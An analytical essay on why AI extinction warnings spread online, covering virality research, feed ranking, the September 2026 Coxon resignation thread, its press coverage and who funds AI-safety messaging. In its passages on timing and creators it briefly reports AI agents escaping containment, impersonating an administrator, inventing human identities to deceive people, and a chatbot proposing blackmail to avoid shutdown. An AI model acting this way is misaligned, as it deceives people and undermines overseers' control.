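The effect of emotional wording also varies with the subject. *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science* found that each positive word in tweets about COVID-19 research was associated with 7.5% more retweets, while negative words made no detectable difference. *Negativity Spreads More than Positivity on Twitter* found that negative wording predicted retweets of tweets about the unrest in Ferguson, Missouri, while positive wording did not. The result closest to AI comes from *How Do Terms of Service Influence Social Media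 User Dynamics* (2026), which examined posts about online privacy. More anxious wording was associated with more engagement when the post was about a privacy risk, and hardly at all when it was about something else. People may respond to anxious wording when it seems to suit the subject, in which case it would help extinction warnings draw engagement.

### False news and the shape of its spread

Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral (2018) compared how true and false stories spread on Twitter, using stories that fact-checkers had rated. They traced about 126,000 sharing cascades, each the tree of reposts that grows from one original post. False stories spread faster and further, and users were about 70% more likely to retweet them. The difference remained when the researchers removed automated accounts, so people were largely responsible. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion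 of true vs. false social media rumors* found that cascades of false rumours on Twitter lasted 150 hours on average, against 72 for true ones, and that false rumours contained more words of fear, disgust and surprise.

Vosoughi and colleagues also reported that false stories travelled in longer chains from one user to the next. But large cascades tend to have longer chains whatever they are about. When Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, compared true and false stories with cascades of the same size, the differences in shape almost entirely vanished. Stanford News (2021) explained that if a true story and a false one had each reached 100 people, nobody could tell them apart from the pattern of sharing. False stories seem to be more infectious, but a platform could not flag them by the shape of their spread alone.

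An AI warning can spread quickly and still be true. Fact-checkers can't yet rate a prediction of human extinction, but they can rate the factual claims that come with it, such as the story of the drone test.

### What ranking adds

Users once saw posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Most large platforms now use engagement ranking, which orders a feed by the predicted chance that a user will click, reply, like or share. In April 2023 Twitter's software predicted the chance of ten such actions for each tweet, including retweeting, replying and lingering on it for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

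The software can then combine the predictions into one score by multiplying the probability of each action by a weight and adding up the results. In this example, with invented numbers, the platform values a reply ten times as much as a like:

| Action | Weight | Calm post about AI | Frightening post about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 6% | 3% |
| Repost | 4 | 1% | 2% |
| Reply | 10 | 0.5% | 3% |
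| **Score** | | **0.15** | **0.41** |

For the calm post, the sum is 1 × 0.06 + 4 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.005, or 0.15. The frightening post gets half as many likes but scores much higher and ranks above it in the feed, because more people reply to it. If each action counted equally, the scores would be 0.075 and 0.08, almost a tie. The score also counts a reply calling the author a crank the same as one that agrees, so critics who argue with a warning can help it spread.

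Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 to study the effects of the platform's ranking. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users judged that the ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more anxiety, by 0.23, than the most recent ones. They also said that the ranked tweets made them feel slightly more anxious. This is stronger evidence against the ranking than a count of popular tweets would be, because the comparison accounts for people's choices about whom to follow.

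The audit covered tweets of all kinds and did not report results for AI tweets separately. Its participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. If the result still holds for AI posts, a post that accuses AI companies of recklessness may gain more from ranking than one that only expresses worry, because anger gained twice as much as anxiety in the audit.

Overall, users liked the ranked tweets very slightly more than those in the chronological feed, but they valued the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones. When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets by what users said they wanted to see, anger and anxiety both fell.

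### Whether a feed changes minds

A ranked feed may change what people see without changing their opinions. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. The users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but the study, published in 2023, found no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation. A related experiment removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. They saw less political news, but their opinions did not detectably change.

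Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found a possible reason for such results. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned users of X (formerly Twitter) to either the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks; 4,965 people completed the experiment. Those who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative on several current issues, while those who moved the other way hardly changed. For example, users who moved to the ranked feed were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

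Gauthier and colleagues think this happened because the ranked feed introduced people to conservative activists, whom they followed and kept following after the ranking was turned off. If so, the Meta experiment may have found no effect because it turned the ranking off after users had already followed accounts it had shown them. The two studies also differ in platform and year, so this explanation is plausible but not settled.

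Researchers found that X's ranking promoted conservative posts and demoted those of traditional news organisations. If X still ranks posts this way, its users may be more likely to see a warning in the author's own words than in a news report that includes a critic's response.

In a smaller experiment, published in *Science* in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues changed only the order of posts within X's ranked feed. For about ten days, their browser extension moved posts expressing hostility to political opponents up or down, which shifted people's feelings about the opposing party by roughly two points on a 100-point scale. All of these experiments measured political attitudes, so it is still unknown whether a feed full of extinction warnings would make people more worried about extinction.

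### How a post grows

Suppose that each time someone sees a post, it leads on average to R further views, because some viewers share it. One initial view then leads to R more, those lead to R², and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

One initial view leads to a total of 10 views when R is 0.90 and 100 when R is 0.99. A post that is a tenth more infectious can therefore get ten times as many views. If R is 1 or more, the formula gives no limit, and the post keeps spreading until it starts to run out of people who haven't seen it.

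A weak preference for emotional language can therefore have large effects, mainly on posts that were already close to sustaining themselves. If one moral-emotional word raises sharing by 12%, it raises a post's R from 0.80 to 0.896 and its expected total views per initial view from 5 to 9.6. For a post with an R of 0.20, the same word raises the total only from 1.25 to 1.29.

R, the average number of further shares each share leads to, depends on how likely a viewer is to share the post and how many new views each share brings. Mrinank Sharma's February 2026 post announcing his resignation from Anthropic, in which he warned that "the world is in peril", drew about a million views and 5,000 reposts in 48 hours (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). That is about one repost for every 200 views, so each repost had to bring about 200 new views to keep R at 1.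 Most people have too few active followers for that, but one repost by a celebrity can bring hundreds of thousands of views.

The size of the first audience also matters. If 2,000 people initially see a post and R is 0.95, the expected total is 40,000 views. If a famous account shows a duller post to 2 million people and R is only 0.10, the expected total is about 2.2 million.

A real post's R falls as more of the sharers' followers have already seen the post, and it can jump when a large account shares it. Still, *Infectivity enhances prediction of viral cascades in Twitter* (Li, Cranmer and colleagues, 2019) showed that estimating a post's infectiousness from its early retweets improves predictions of whether it will go viral.

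### Broadcasts that look like contagion

Sharad Goel, Ashton Anderson and colleagues (2016) studied nearly a billion posts on Twitter, including news stories, videos, pictures and petitions, and found that how widely a post spread depended mostly on its largest single broadcast, meaning one account whose post a great many people shared directly. Long chains of sharing from friend to friend mattered less. The study measured the average number of steps between any two people in a sharing tree, which is about 2 if everyone reposts directly from the author and higher if the post passes along long chains. This average was usually low, even for very popular posts.

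The same pattern appeared during the Ebola scare. *How did Ebola information spread on twitter* examined 192,209 tweets about the disease and their 12.4 million retweets. About 91% of the retweets came directly from the original tweet, and the average number of steps between two people was 2.27. Public alarm can therefore be widespread even when few people pass it along in chains. *Social Contagion* (2012), comparing Twitter with the news-sharing site Digg, found that a well-connected user who joins a cascade makes it much broader but not much deeper.

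These figures are partly guesswork. Platforms usually credit a repost to the original author, even if the user found the post through someone else's repost, so researchers have to infer the real path. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) found that reconstructing the paths on Twitter and Bluesky substantially changed which users appeared influential, but nobody has the true paths to check the reconstructions against. Petitions may also spread differently from news. When Juul and Ugander reanalysed Goel's data, cascades of videos, pictures, news and petitions still differed in shape when they were the same size. An open letter that the public can sign is a kind of petition, so research on news stories may be a poor guide to how it spreads.

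Posts about a subject can also surge with little sharing, when many people react separately to the same event. Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026), in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, tried to distinguish this from spread between users. They studied seventeen groups on Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, including AI researchers, artists opposed to AI, economists and marine biologists. In their model, a user can start posting about a subject either because accounts they follow are doing so or because of something outside the network. They fitted the model to data from the weeks around the January 2025 release of R1, an AI model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

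The groups that reacted most strongly to the release were not always the ones in which the subject spread most strongly between users. The release was a product launch, and people may respond differently to a warning. But when thousands of people post about an open letter on the day newspapers report it, it is similarly unclear whether they were alarmed by one another's posts or by a headline they had all read.

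### Posts about AI, before and after the pause letter

Early studies suggest that expertise didn't guarantee an audience on Twitter and that AI risk was already a minor subject there. *Tweeting AI* (2017) found that AI experts' tweets about AI got fewer retweets than other people's. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019) found that in a small sample of 172 tweets about AI from the spring of 2019, eight, or about 5%, concerned existential risk, about the same share as for discrimination or economic inequality.

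For *Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations*, Jess and Bayhan (2024) collected tweets from the two weeks before and after news of the pause letter broke. They searched for the words "risk", "danger" and "harm", which they considered the most salient in the letter. The number of tweets containing these words jumped on 28 March 2023, when the news first appeared, and returned to its usual level the next day. Retweets of a few influential accounts made up much of the jump, as Goel's findings would suggest.

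The letter barely changed the tone of the conversation, which was slightly positive on average both before and after it. On Jess and Bayhan's preferred measure, which runs from −1 to 1, the daily average stayed between 0.02 and 0.18. A sudden rise in the use of "risk" therefore does not prove that people became gloomier about AI.

The study has serious limits. It covers a network of only 1,323 accounts, and Jess and Bayhan searched only for posts that contained "ChatGPT" or "OpenAI" together with a term such as "LLM" or "generative". They did this to find knowledgeable users, but the search would have missed an ordinary person who wrote that Elon Musk wanted to stop AI before it killed everyone. They also describe use of the risk words as dispersed across the network, which is hard to reconcile with a jump that came largely from a few accounts.

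Critics drew attention to the letter too. Know Your Meme's *Open Letter to Pause AI* records a thread by the linguist Emily Bender, who called the letter "dripping with #Aihype". The thread's main tweet got more than 1,400 likes in two days. Anyone who first heard of the letter from Bender learned about the warning and the case against it together.

### From *AI 2027* to the viral essays of 2026

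The reach of different warnings is often hard to compare. In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of a race to build superintelligence, with one ending in which AI wipes out humanity. They reported that almost a million people visited its website within a few weeks. Those visitors had at least opened the page, whereas X counts a view each time it displays a post, even if the person scrolls past it or has already seen it.

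Matt Shumer, the head of a small AI company, published a 5,000-word essay on X on 10 February 2026. Fortune republished it the next day as *Something big is happening in AI* (2026). This version begins "Think back to February 2020" and compares the state of AI to the last weeks before COVID-19 changed everything. It mainly warns that AI will upend society much sooner than most people expect, so it is only partly comparable to the extinction warnings. *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole* reported more than 20 million views within 24 hours and 65 million after two days. QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026) put the figure at 73 million at about the same time and called X's figures "not-always-reliable".

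Shumer's essay shows how hard it is to separate the causes of a post's success after the fact. Its comparison with COVID-19 is emotional and easy to grasp, so readers may have been eager to share it. X's ranking may have favoured the essay because readers argued about it. Fortune and the business magazine Inc. also covered it within two days, which gave people who don't use X a reason to look at it. Ten days after the essay first appeared, Fortune published a rebuttal, *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Shumer got right* (2026), in which Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier called the essay's tone irresponsible. The rebuttal will have introduced some readers to the essay. Only X has the data to measure how much each cause contributed.

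Resignation posts make a slightly better comparison because they are more alike. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he posted that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Lichtenberg, that post drew 6.1 million views. Sharma's drew about a million in its first two days, while the resignation thread of September 2026 passed 100 million within days. Lichtenberg considers the thread's message nearly identical to Leike's. If that is right, the wording is unlikely to explain a sixteenfold difference, and the audience, the sharers and the timing are more likely explanations. Lichtenberg later describes the 100 million views as "over 100 million accounts", which overstates the reach because one account can produce many views.

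## The September 2026 resignation thread, step by step

The most widely viewed resignation warning so far came from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who was little known outside AI. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. On 8 September 2026, he announced on X that he had left Anthropic.

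### The first day

Coxon gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before posting his thread on X, as Pearl (2026) pointed out in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*. Sceptics found that the newspaper's story appeared 18 minutes before the thread, according to the software developer paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. Coxon posted the thread at 8:04 p.m. New York time.

The thread has seven posts. In the first, Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". In the third, he wrote that people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade", a line that many outlets quoted. He added that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but admit in private that they are afraid. He then addressed why they carry on. He thought many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what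 was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but trusted nobody else to get there first.

Coxon described no new experiment or accident, and Pearl noted that Coxon acknowledged revealing no secrets about what AI's leaders believe. Coxon was hopeful about agreements between American companies to slow down, but thought that preventing a global race might require a sacrifice as great as a temporary ban on improving AI models' capabilities. In the last post, he asked researchers at the companies whether they would put their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions".

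Several of them did speak up. At 9:27 p.m., 83 minutes after the thread appeared, Evan Hubinger quoted the third post and wrote that Coxon was correct. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

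Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected more replies over the next two days. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know how likely literal extinction was, but found the current pace "frankly terrifying". Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Drake Thomas of Anthropic said he would burn his equity for a 1% better chance of survival. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that his day job had been to think about how to stop AI from killing everyone.

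The companies' official responses were much blander. Anthropic told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets, according to paddo. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said, though, that the time called for "extreme caution".

### Television, politicians and two chief executives

By the evening of Wednesday 9 September, Coxon had spoken to Axios and Time, and he told Anderson Cooper on CNN that he was less scared of today's models than of the prospect of AI making itself more intelligent. Wired also interviewed him. Somebody created a Wikipedia article about him that day, and the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously. On the BBC's *Newsnight*, Geoffrey Hinton said that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". By Thursday morning, Paul Christiano, another well-known researcher,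 had said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

American politicians from both parties responded within about 48 hours. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Lichtenberg found this response quicker and more bipartisan than the response to any of the four earlier exits and mass statements he counted. However, Sanders was already drafting his bill when the thread gave him an occasion for it.

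Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded that weekend with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on Saturday. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026) reports an interview in which he called the speed of progress a warning sign that the industry needed to slow down, and quotes him as saying that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks. According to paddo, he told CNN on Sunday that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Sam Altman, meanwhile, told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety.

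In paddo's view, Amodei accepted Coxon's account of the problem but proposed the opposite response. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". They do disagree, but less than paddo suggests, since Coxon also welcomed pacing agreements and said a ban might be needed to prevent a global race. They differ more on who should decide. Coxon objected to private companies making this choice for everyone, while Amodei's essay, on paddo's reading, lets Anthropic set its own pace with outside evaluators watching.

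President Trump responded on Truth Social. The technology writer Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accused him of deliberately mixing false talk of doom with well-founded worries about pollution, jobs and the resources AI uses. Coxon was friendlier on Fox News. He said Trump could make "a good solid deal with China" and agreed with Trump's post that "global warming doomsday scenarios were overplayed".

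### What the view counts cover

Published view counts for the thread range from 24 million to 169 million, mostly because people counted different posts on different days.

| Post | Views | Reposts | Replies | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon's announcement | Over 100 million | about 164,000 by 13 September | not reported | By 10 September |
| Coxon's opening post | 169 million | 164,000 | not reported | Morning of 13 September |
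| Coxon's third post | 24.1 million | 13,800 | 1,320 | 10 September |
| Hubinger's post quoting it | 40.2 million | 9,280 | 4,660 | 10 September |
| Wang's post | 2.0 million | 4,010 | 846 | 10 September |
| Thomas's post | 1.0 million | 431 | 294 | 10 September |
| Wolfe's post | 0.5 million | 209 | 82 | 10 September |

The first figure comes from Lichtenberg, the second from paddo and the rest from Zeteo. None is a total for the thread, and adding up the figures for the seven posts could count the same reader up to seven times. The figures also aren't counts of people, although Goertzel (2026) wrote in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that more than a hundred million people had read the post within a day.

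Lichtenberg's figure is probably for the opening post. If so, X had shown the third post less than a quarter as often by 10 September, and many people who saw the opening post on X probably never reached the sentence about AI killing everyone. They saw a researcher accuse two companies of gambling with lives, and learned about the extinction warning from Hubinger or the news, if at all.

X showed Hubinger's post about 1.7 times as often as the post it quoted. This is partly because a quote post appears in feeds on its own, while the third post of a thread mainly reaches people who open the thread. Confirmation from inside the company probably helped too. Coxon had claimed that senior people were privately afraid, which an outsider could not check, and 83 minutes later a senior person said so publicly and put a number on it. Hubinger also admitted that his own field had no plan for superintelligence.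 People seldom volunteer such things about their own work, so this admission is better evidence of his sincerity than his agreement alone.

Hubinger's post got more views than the one it quoted, but less approval. It drew three and a half times as many replies, about two thirds as many reposts, and less than half as many likes (57,100 against 119,000). People seem to have wanted to argue with it or question it more than share it. A feed that weights replies heavily would still have shown it widely.

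Agreement from an insider was not enough by itself, either. Wang worked at Anthropic too and spoke for a group of peers, yet X showed Hubinger's post twenty times as often. Hubinger had replied much earlier, had a more impressive title and gave a probability that fits in a headline. We can't tell from the view counts how much each of these advantages contributed.

### Why this resignation spread

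Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before. paddo calculates that Coxon's opening post got 28 times as many views as Jan Leike's 2024 post about leaving OpenAI. Writers have offered at least four explanations for the difference.

The most popular explanation for the thread's reach is timing. When Wired asked Coxon why his statements broke through, he said it was "basically a question of timing" and pointed to AI systems escaping their test environments. *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. During 2026, more people outside the industry began to think that AI might affect them, as OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and OpenAI announced a breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem in fluid mathematics.

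Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, counted three major incidents of AI agents getting out of containment. The most recent became public only days before Coxon resigned, though OpenAI seems to have known about it for many months without disclosing it. OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to coordinate tasks. They also posed as the site's administrator, using a username that swapped one Latin letter for an almost identical Cyrillic one. In an incident at Britain's AI Security Institute, agents invented human identities to deceive people. Such incidents gave reporters concrete events to describe alongside predictions. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, adds that people were already worried about jobs and data centres' heavy power use, and concludes that the fear, unlike the message,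 was new.

Timing distinguishes Coxon from Leike, and from Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February, months before the Hugging Face attack. It explains less well why the employees' letter of July 2026 had no comparable effect. OpenAI had disclosed the attack only the week before, and more than 1,100 people from inside the industry signed. But they asked in careful language for the means to slow down later, and none of them had quit and could tell the story on television. The September warning was also blunter, and more had happened by then.

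paddo favours a second explanation, confirmation from colleagues. After earlier resignations the people still in the building kept quiet, and this time they agreed. Zvi Mowshowitz called it a preference cascade, the same release of hidden opinions that Kuran saw in the revolutions of 1989. That fits the replies well, especially Wang's, and Coxon's last post had practically invited it. As an explanation of the reach it is harder to test. Hubinger may have made the thread spread, or may have replied because it was already spreading, and no published figure shows how many views it had at 9:27 p.m.

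Colleagues' agreement is also weaker evidence about the danger than it looks. Hubinger, Wang, Thomas, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, who all backed Coxon's account, work at Anthropic. They share information and probably many assumptions, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than five independent judgements would be. It is good evidence of what people at Anthropic believe, which was the claim Coxon had made.

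The third explanation is that Coxon gave up money by resigning. He told Axios that he did not stand to profit from any rise in Anthropic's value, because he had left before his shares vested, or became his to keep. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that he was two months short. Giving up pay makes a warning more credible, and it answers the charge that he was advertising a company he partly owned. But it probably did little to cause the first burst of sharing, because the thread doesn't mention his equity and he spoke to Axios the following day.

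The same facts left Coxon open to criticism. Because his stay was short, he had less equity to lose and less time to observe the company. Reports of how long he stayed range from six weeks to four months. paddo gives four months but also says that he joined in July, which would make it ten weeks at most. Most of Coxon's three years were at OpenAI, and he worked on training models, not on alignment.

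The fourth explanation is preparation. The Journal had already published its exclusive when the thread appeared, and three accounts that post about AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. On the same day, Joe Rogan's podcast released an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. All this could have given the thread a larger initial audience. But embargoed stories and shares from friendly accounts are common, and most prepared announcements get nowhere near 100 million views. Lambert thinks that neither Coxon nor the others posting about the risk expected the thread to spread so far.

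None of the four needs to have a large effect. In the simple model in which each view leads to R further views, a post with an R of 0.80 gets 5 views for every initial one. A post with an R of 0.993 gets about 140, or 28 times as many, though its R is only about a quarter higher. With some luck, a nervous public, a quick endorsement and a newspaper story could together raise R by that much.

Readers reposted Coxon's opening post about once per 1,000 views, compared with about once per 200 for Sharma's, which counts against the idea that they were unusually keen to pass the warning on. Sharma's count covers 48 hours and Coxon's more than four days, and the repost rate tends to fall as a post reaches people who are less interested. Even so, large accounts, X's ranking and people arriving from the news are more likely to explain the difference in reach than eager sharing by ordinary users.

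### The public relations dispute

On 24 September the technology publication Pirate Wires, citing unnamed sources, reported that a public relations firm called DEY., which represents many prominent people in AI safety, was booking Coxon's interviews. A forum user, SmokingJoe (2026), reposted the publication's announcement in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. One source said that the firm had also booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to coincide with Coxon going public. Pirate Wires contrasted this with Coxon's insistence that he wasn't working with any third-party organisations. The next day the conservative site RedState picked up the story in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (Smith, 2026), which treated it as proof that the denial was false.

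Whether it was false depends on dates that the announcement leaves out. It was true if Coxon posted alone and hired a firm two days later, when hundreds of reporters called, but false if Coxon already had one. The claim about Soares, if correct, suggests that somebody at DEY. knew of the resignation beforehand, but that doesn't mean the firm was already working for Coxon. Anonymous sources can't settle the matter, but emails or a dated contract would.

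Lambert had already described much of the organisation two weeks earlier, calling it "an opportunistic media coordination" rather than a mass political campaign. He suspected that Coxon had told AI safety groups about his plan in advance and asked them to spread the word, which Lambert considers normal practice. Lambert thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, and he complains that many people at the leading companies are out of touch. Yet he is convinced that Coxon acted in good faith, partly because established researchers who know Coxon vouched for him.

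On 15 September, Ben Goertzel, a veteran AI researcher, complained that reporters had portrayed Coxon as a programmer who took a fresh look at his work and became frightened. Goertzel argued that Coxon had belonged to the effective altruism movement before he worked on a leading model. He cited a 2021 fellowship at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly taken money from effective altruist funds, and a 2022 scholarship from a foundation among the movement's largest donors. Goertzel concedes that the exact amount of the scholarship is "online gossip", and paddo considers the whole funding trail weak evidence.

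If Goertzel is right, the resignation reflects a concern Coxon brought to Anthropic and kept, more than a discovery made there. That makes it weaker evidence about what insiders see. It doesn't weaken Hubinger's statement in the same way, and it doesn't imply that Coxon was dishonest. Goertzel himself writes that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt".

A person can have help with the press and still be sincere. Someone who truly expects a catastrophe has good reason to call a newspaper first, and the groups behind the AI letters have used embargoes and prepared quotations for years. The denial matters more than the bookings because, when help is hidden, readers mistake an arranged burst of interviews for a spontaneous one and overestimate how many people independently found the warning important.

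### Complaints about the coverage

Critics on the right suspected a campaign for regulation. Two days after the thread, Stauffer (2026), in *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*, said that the warnings coincided with a push for new rules, and a week later Welborn (2026), in *Who's Orchestrating The AI-Hysteria Campaign?*, asked who was behind the panic. On the left, where critics suspected the industry, Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, described a billionaires' campaign to profit from people's fear. Bode thinks tales of doom make software sound more capable than it is, make it easier to pass laws that protect large companies, and distract from corruption and the harm AI already does.

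So one side suspected the thread was a plot against the AI companies, and the other suspected it was a plot by them. Each side can point to somebody who benefited, but that is weak evidence because almost any big news event benefits somebody. Neither side has shown that the people it suspects caused the coverage.

The critics have a stronger case about how reporters handled the claims. Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, found "remarkably" little questioning of where the claims came from. Journalists assumed that people who build a technology must know best what it will do to the world, and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar complaint about how the news was constructing expertise. In Ball's example, Hinton endorsed the 10% figure on *Newsnight*, and the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god." It would have been better to ask how Hinton or Hubinger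 had arrived at the number, which is a personal judgement and not a measurement.

Labels also contributed to the thread's impact. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, called Hubinger "a serving executive", while Ball grouped him with the "foot soldiers" of AI. Zeteo announced nine experts warning that AI "could kill us all very soon", although one of them, Wolfe, had said he didn't know the odds of extinction. Bode objected to the New York Times presenting Coxon as a whistleblower. The word does suggest hidden facts, and the thread contains none.

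Bode was careless too. He wrote that the press had told the public that software had "gained human-level awareness", and that Coxon was mainly concerned about software that had become sentient. Coxon didn't mention awareness or sentience. He predicted that AI systems would soon be superhuman and said that their makers feared them. A system could be dangerous in the ways he described without being aware of anything.

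The coverage also had points in its favour. Stanciuc, whose article appeared at 3:33 a.m. in New York, seven and a half hours after the thread, took care to explain that Coxon had called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. paddo argues that none of the complaints about coordination undermines the confirmation from people still employed at the companies. It is news when a senior researcher says on the record that his employer has no plan for superintelligence, whether or not a publicist was involved.

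Some outlets printed the doubts alongside the warning. On 10 September, Fortune ran Lichtenberg's article asking why the thread had spread. The same day it ran *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, in which Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon never told people what to do about the warning. Coxon had suggested agreements between companies and a possible ban, but nothing that an ordinary reader could act on. A month later Fortune published *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026). Ball's complaint therefore applies better to live television than to magazines, which had more time to look for objections.

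## Who organises and pays for the spread

The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for online creators, required participants to devote 60% of their output during the programme to AI's effects on society. It ended early in 2026 with an event in Berkeley, California, where people who usually made videos about romance novels, climate change or technology tips got advice on warning the public that AI could wipe out humanity. The Washington Post described the event that April in an article that also ran in the Philadelphia Inquirer as *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026).

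Over the previous decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. Some groups in this movement now pay to reach the general public, while investors and executives with fortunes in AI pay for a competing message.

### Renting an audience

*Superintelligent AI*, the home page of the British nonprofit ControlAI, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence and asks visitors to take action. ControlAI's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, far fewer than videos it paid for on other channels. One that it paid another channel to co-produce drew 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of SciShow, YouTube star Hank Green's science programme, drew 1.8 million. ControlAI also seeks support from lawmakers, and its home page links to a December 2025 Guardian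 report that scores of British parliamentarians had joined a call to regulate the most powerful AI systems.

ControlAI paid to reach Green's audience through a sponsored episode on his channel. Green told the Post that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", and that he wants viewers to hear a variety of opinions. The episode is therefore not evidence that he finds the warning convincing, though his comments suggest that the sponsorship left him free to disagree.

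The Future of Life Institute runs a larger programme for creators. According to its *Digital Media Accelerator*, the institute prefers people who already have a following and will talk about AI safety regularly. It might pay for a daily TikTok news account, for example, or a short series about jobs on an education channel. In September 2026 it prioritised videos about the industry's "race-to-replace", harmful incidents and the loss of control over advanced systems. By April it had funded 30 projects, and it planned to spend $100,000 a month.

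The Frame Fellowship trains newcomers to communicate about AI safety. Singh (2026) reported in *The Quest To Find The Next Big Communicators In AI Safety* that it chose 11 creators from more than 150 applicants, and that they produced over 260 pieces with an estimated 7 million views, or about 27,000 views each. Of these creators, 60% later received money or contracts from the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and similar groups. One fellow, Michaël Trazzi, organised a protest of more than 200 people outside the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The New York Times and The Atlantic covered the protest.

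One objection is that creators succeed by frightening people. Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel Species has more than 300,000 subscribers, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped at first. To attract more viewers, Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. He says the video went on to reach 10 million views.

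OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers" after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. A Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a recent book on superintelligence. That suggests the suspect knew the book's argument, but it doesn't show that the book or any paid campaign caused the attack.

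### The Future of Life Institute's money

The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025, which auditors signed in June 2026, show spending of $46.2 million. This included $26.7 million in grants to other charities, $5.8 million for marketing and communications, and $5.0 million for staff pay. Nearly all the income came from the Lightcone Foundation, which gave $45.2 million and shares a director with the institute. All other donors together gave about $37,000.

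The foundation probably holds what remains of a 2021 gift from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* lists him as the institute's largest donor by far and states that part of the gift serves as an endowment. Ergin, in *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Concerns Over FLI’s Shift In Strategy*, put the donation at $500 million and reported that Buterin disagrees with the institute's recent focus on political action and would rather it support open-source defensive technology. The institute says he has no role in its decisions, which is easy to believe given his public disagreement.

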